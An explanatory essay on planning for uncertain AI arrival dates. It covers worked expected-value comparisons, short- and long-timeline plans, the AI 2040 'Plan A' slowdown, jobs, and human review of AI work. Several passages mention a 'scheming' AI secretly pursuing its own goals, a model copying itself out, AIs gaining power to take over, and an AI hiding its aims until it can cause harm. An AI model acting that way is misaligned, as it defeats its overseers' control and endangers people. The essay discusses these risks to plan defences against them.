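A plan should allow for the whole range of possible dates. An action that makes sense for the median date may be useless if AI arrives earlier, and a poor use of the extra time if it arrives later. Ord shows this in *Broad Timelines* by dividing one of Kokotajlo's forecasts for TED-AI by US presidential term. The forecast, which Kokotajlo has since moved earlier, gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

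Ord thinks ministers who hear about this uncertainty may choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because experts will probably disagree until AI is already changing the world, and by then only crude emergency measures will be available.

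### Comparing a quick project with a slow one

The value of an action depends on how likely each date is, how much the action would help if that date proved correct, and whether people could finish it in time. Planners can combine these by multiplying the action's value in each case by the chance of that case, then adding the results.

Suppose AI could match experts within 3 years, in 3 to 10 years, or later. A quick project, such as writing an emergency plan, is worth 10, 8 and 4 in those three cases. The later AI matches experts, the less the plan is worth, because it goes out of date. A slow project, such as founding a research institute, is worth 0, 10 and 20, because the institute needs time to grow.

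| Within 3 years | 3 to 10 years | Later | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 7.4 | **10** |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | **8.6** | 5.5 |
| 45% | 50% | 5% | **8.7** | 6 |
| 55% | 5% | 40% | 7.5 | **8.5** |

In the top row, the quick project is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.4.

The bottom two rows show that planning for the median date can lead to the wrong choice. With chances of 45%, 50% and 5%, the median date is 3 to 10 years away. If AI arrived then, the slow project would be worth 10 and the quick one 8. But the quick project is the better choice overall, because there is a 45% chance that the slow one would come too late. With chances of 55%, 5% and 40%, the median date is less than three years away, when the slow project would be worthless. But the slow project is the better choice overall, because it would be worth so much if AI arrived late.

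People can sometimes agree on a plan without agreeing on the date. If the chance of arrival in 3 to 10 years stays at 40%, the two projects are equally good when the chance of arrival within 3 years is also 40%. Two people who put the chance of arrival within 3 years at 10% and 35% should therefore both choose the slow project.

A group can also do both kinds of project. With the chances in the top row, the first slow project is worth 10. If a second slow project would add only 5, a second team would add more by taking the quick project, which is worth 7.4.

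The values are usually harder to estimate than the chances, because forecasters publish dates but not how much each project would help. Someone who doesn't trust either set of numbers can test plans against a few very different futures and avoid any that fail badly in one of them. The think tank CFG has written five AI scenarios for this purpose, including one in which progress levels off and one in which AI rapidly improves itself.

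### If AI arrives within a few years

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked what AI companies should do if AI can replace their top researchers by 2027. He thought that if a company promised to follow a plan that delayed it by no more than three months, nobody would have a good enough plan to give it. His median forecast was 2027, but he argued that even people with later medians should want a plan if they gave such early dates more than about a 10% chance.

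He set two minimum goals. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must be able to prevent anyone from stealing the model and prevent the model from copying itself elsewhere. And if the first AI that greatly speeds up research is "scheming", or secretly working towards its own goals, the company must be able to detect or stop it. The company will probably rely on that AI to make its successors safe, so a scheming one could corrupt them all.

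Hobbhahn deliberately assumed there would be no scientific breakthrough, no major treaty and no company willing to stop. These assumptions are sensible for a plan that may have only two or three years to work, but they leave out what governments could do. A reader who pointed this out in a comment on *What's the short timeline plan?* suggested a second plan, in which the US government supervises AI development much more closely, improves security and slows the race between companies.

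Another essay, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, gives top priority to finding safe ways to hand research over to AI agents. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. In her view, safety work will be slow if people check everything the AIs do, but if they don't, they may give the AIs enough power to take over.

Cotra proposes redirecting AI labour from improving AI capabilities to safety research and defence, and starting the slowest work first. The order matters because plentiful AI labour will shorten some jobs much more than others. For example, an AI might design a better protective mask in an afternoon, but a factory would still need months to make enough masks. People can therefore leave some design work for later but should build the factory early.

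### If there is more time

More time makes it worthwhile to train people, build institutions and do basic research. Ord's examples of slow work include founding a research field, completing a PhD, writing a book and rising through a large organisation. In 2009, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members. A project that grows like this does most of its good in later years, so a planner who looks only three years ahead will undervalue it.

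Ord, who once thought it was too late to write another book about AI, gives only about a 20% chance that AI will transform the world within five years. A book takes about that long to have much effect, from planning to being read, so a new one would keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

That figure depends on Ord's fairly late dates. If there were a 60% chance of transformation within five years, the book would keep only 40% of its value, and the author should probably do something quicker. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI's arrival.

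If AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035 the US will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead, and China may have overtaken the West in making chips. Ord therefore advises people not to tailor every plan to today's politicians and companies. He also warns against claims that will look foolish if AI takes longer. If a campaigner persuades people that AI will transform the world by 2028 and it doesn't, they may ignore her in 2034, when the warning is more urgent.

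### What can wait for better AI

Some work isn't worth starting because AI will soon do it much better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, today's searches matter only for the short time before it does.

However, they argue that people shouldn't leave everything to later AI, because some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a politician or company leader could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the more capable AI that might have helped restore democracy.

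Other opportunities will disappear. The US and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share power with the other. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. But the country that builds it first will have no reason to make the deal afterward.

Institutions can also be slow in ways that intelligence doesn't fix. In 2020, US drug regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice. Even a brilliant AI adviser could not have shortened that period, but legislators could have changed the rule in advance. People also take time to learn, so a minister who first hears about superintelligence during a crisis will find it harder to judge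 an AI's advice than one who has studied the subject for years.

Much of this preparation would waste little if AI progress is slow. For example, letting civil servants use good AI systems and training them to do so would be useful anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started.

They also suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would show that very rapid progress had begun, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. A government could prepare emergency measures now and use them when the event happens, whether in 2027 or 2040. However, it would need to define the event much more precisely. At Anthropic, for example, AI writes most of the code but has sped up overall progress much less, so the company might already have passed a 50% threshold or still be well short of it, depending on the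 measure.

### Should early dates count for more?

Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society give early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. Few people work on AI safety and governance today, and he expects more to do so later, so one extra person may achieve more now than in ten years. He thinks this advantage sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

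Preparing too early is also easier to correct than preparing too late. A government that prepares for AI to match experts in 2028 will waste some money if that doesn't happen, but it can change its plan. If it prepares for 2040 and AI matches experts in 2028, it can't recover the years it could have spent preparing.

Ord suspects that many AI safety specialists are betting on an early date, not just hedging against one. If most do quick projects, nobody will have built the research fields and organisations that would be valuable in the 2030s. A run of emergency projects can also exhaust people and damage their credibility.

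An early date deserves extra attention only if people can do something useful before it. For example, a 30% chance of a disaster that nobody has time to prevent is a poor reason to choose a quick project over a slow one that would help in the other 70% of cases.

Planners can also easily count the same advantage twice. If the quick project in the worked example is worth 10 partly because few others are preparing for early arrival, its value already reflects that neglect. Raising the chance of early arrival from 30% to 60% for the same reason would wrongly reverse the choice. Planners should use the probability they actually believe and account for any extra urgency in the projects' values.

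### What AI safety specialists would prioritise

Specialists' priorities vary with when they expect AGI. The survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked whether people working on threats to humanity's survival should put more or fewer resources into each kind of risk. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's), while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. The average across both groups was −0.14, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

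One explanation is that people who expect AGI later think researchers will have time to solve the problem. But respondents who expected AGI earlier also tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The two groups' priorities may therefore reflect different views of the danger as well as different dates.

Respondents agreed more about the need to prevent people from using AI to seize power, such as by creating a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for this, and the average score was +0.78. When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and work with companies, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

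These answers are a poor guide to how a funder should divide a budget. Readers of the results pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed total budget, and others that funding could grow for every risk. Several popular essays sent to attendees had also argued for more work on human takeovers, though the organisers thought many people had answered before reading them.

### Plan A: delaying superintelligence

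The plans above prepare for AI's arrival without trying to change the date. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that governments slow AI down. In its scenario, called Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China delay it until 2040. The project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work:

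1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. They move the chips to data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor.
3. They set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of top human experts, or TED-AI. They keep these AIs in secure data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
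5. They continue once they are confident of the answer. This happens in 2040 in the scenario, but the pause could last much longer.

Stopping at TED-AI is a compromise. AI at that level could do a great deal of safety research, and the project believes people could still confine it, unlike superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve the safety problem in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years.

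Because AI's abilities are uneven, a pause at TED-AI might come after AI had become superhuman at hacking or persuasion. Governments would therefore need separate limits on dangerous skills as well as on general ability.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the main alternative, a complete and permanent pause called Plan S. Alexander gives several reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements often collapse, and a country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a dangerous AI after a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let a university laboratory train one, and inspectors couldn't monitor every laboratory.

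The people who wrote the plan don't expect it to be adopted. According to Rodriguez and Cox, they give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow it. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers it because he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions.

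Even with a slowdown of this kind, change would come too fast for most career plans. In the scenario, annual economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A public dividend replaces the lost wages.

Many of the objections are political. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI and competition with China as a single problem. They thought the US government would be more likely to take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. Readers of Astral Codex Ten called the plan a wish list, and one asked how it would change if AI improved more slowly.

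The plan also requires companies to publish almost all their AI research, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. A METR researcher writing on Planned Obsolescence supports this idea because, when METR investigated risks at AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance and the companies could redact what it published. But the researcher calls full transparency "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the US would lose much of its lead over China. Outside auditors with more limited access seem more likely.

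These criticisms mostly concern whether governments would adopt the plan, which its authors already consider unlikely. The question about slower progress matters more for planning. Some parts of Plan A would be useful almost regardless of when AI matches human experts, especially equipment that lets countries check what each other's data centres are doing. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that it would cost several billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. It could also support a much less ambitious agreement.

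Finding good ways to verify agreements can take a long time. Ord told Wiblin that the US and the Soviet Union eventually thought of sawing bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. A group that starts looking now for a comparable way to verify AI agreements may not finish in time if AI matches human experts early, but its work could make a later agreement possible.

### Jobs and training

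For decisions about jobs, the date when AI beats unaided experts may matter less than the date when experts stop improving AI's work. Between those dates, AI contributes more than the experts do, but removing the experts would still reduce output.

The expert in the earlier example could produce 60 units a week without AI, but she added only 10 to what the AI produced alone. Her work is worth at most those 10 units to her employer, so her pay could fall long before she stopped being useful. If she could add 10 units to the work of each of five AI systems, her work would be worth up to 50. Workers should therefore look for jobs where one person's judgement can improve a lot of AI output, and governments should prepare for falling wages as well as unemployment.

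The same distinction matters when choosing how long to train. Suppose AI will beat unaided experts in a certain field in four years, but people will keep improving its work until either year 7 or year 14, with equal probability. A six-year degree would then give a student either one useful year or eight, an average of 4.5. A two-year course would give either five or twelve, an average of 8.5. The degree is the better choice only if each year of using it is worth nearly twice as much as a year of using the course.

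A student who looked only at the four-year date would rule out the degree, and one who ignored AI would undervalue the short course. A student could also choose a degree that lets her start work after two years and finish later if human workers are still useful.

Employers face a related problem with junior staff. If AI writes better first drafts than new lawyers, a firm may stop hiring them. But its senior lawyers learned to spot mistakes partly by doing junior work. If the firm will still need people to check AI's work in ten years, it has to keep training some new lawyers, even though they cost more than they contribute at first. If it will need people to check AI's work for only three years, its current senior lawyers may be enough.

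### Human review

An organisation that requires a person to review AI's work should decide what the review is for. If it is meant to catch mistakes, the organisation can test whether it does. A hospital could have doctors review a random half of its AI's routine scan reports, then have independent specialists check both halves for errors. If review improves accuracy enough to justify the doctors' time, the hospital should keep it. If the doctors introduce errors into more reports than they fix, the hospital should change how they work or stop asking them to correct routine reports.

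The hospital would have to repeat the test as its AI improved. Even then, the test could miss a very rare kind of disaster, because a few thousand ordinary reports may contain no example of it. Suppose human review reduces the value of a company's ordinary output from $90 million a year to $88 million, but also reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The review costs $2 million a year and prevents $5 million in expected losses, so it is worth keeping even though it makes everyday work worse. Such disasters are a particular concern if an AI might hide its aims, because it could do excellent work until it had a chance to cause serious harm.

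Once human review no longer improves the work or makes disasters less likely, it needs another justification. The strongest is accountability. A patient may want a doctor who will explain a decision and answer for it, and citizens may want an elected official to decide whether to go to war, even if an AI would make fewer mistakes. People can reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to keep human control over such decisions, but they should know they are making that trade.

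Reviewing an AI's decisions for accountability is a different job. A doctor who tries to redo a better AI's diagnosis will mostly add delay and errors. She would be more useful asking what the patient wants, making sure the hospital records the decision, and arranging an appeal if the patient objects. She also needs enough time and authority to refuse the AI's recommendation. If she has to approve 200 decisions an hour, she will be blamed for decisions she has no real control over.
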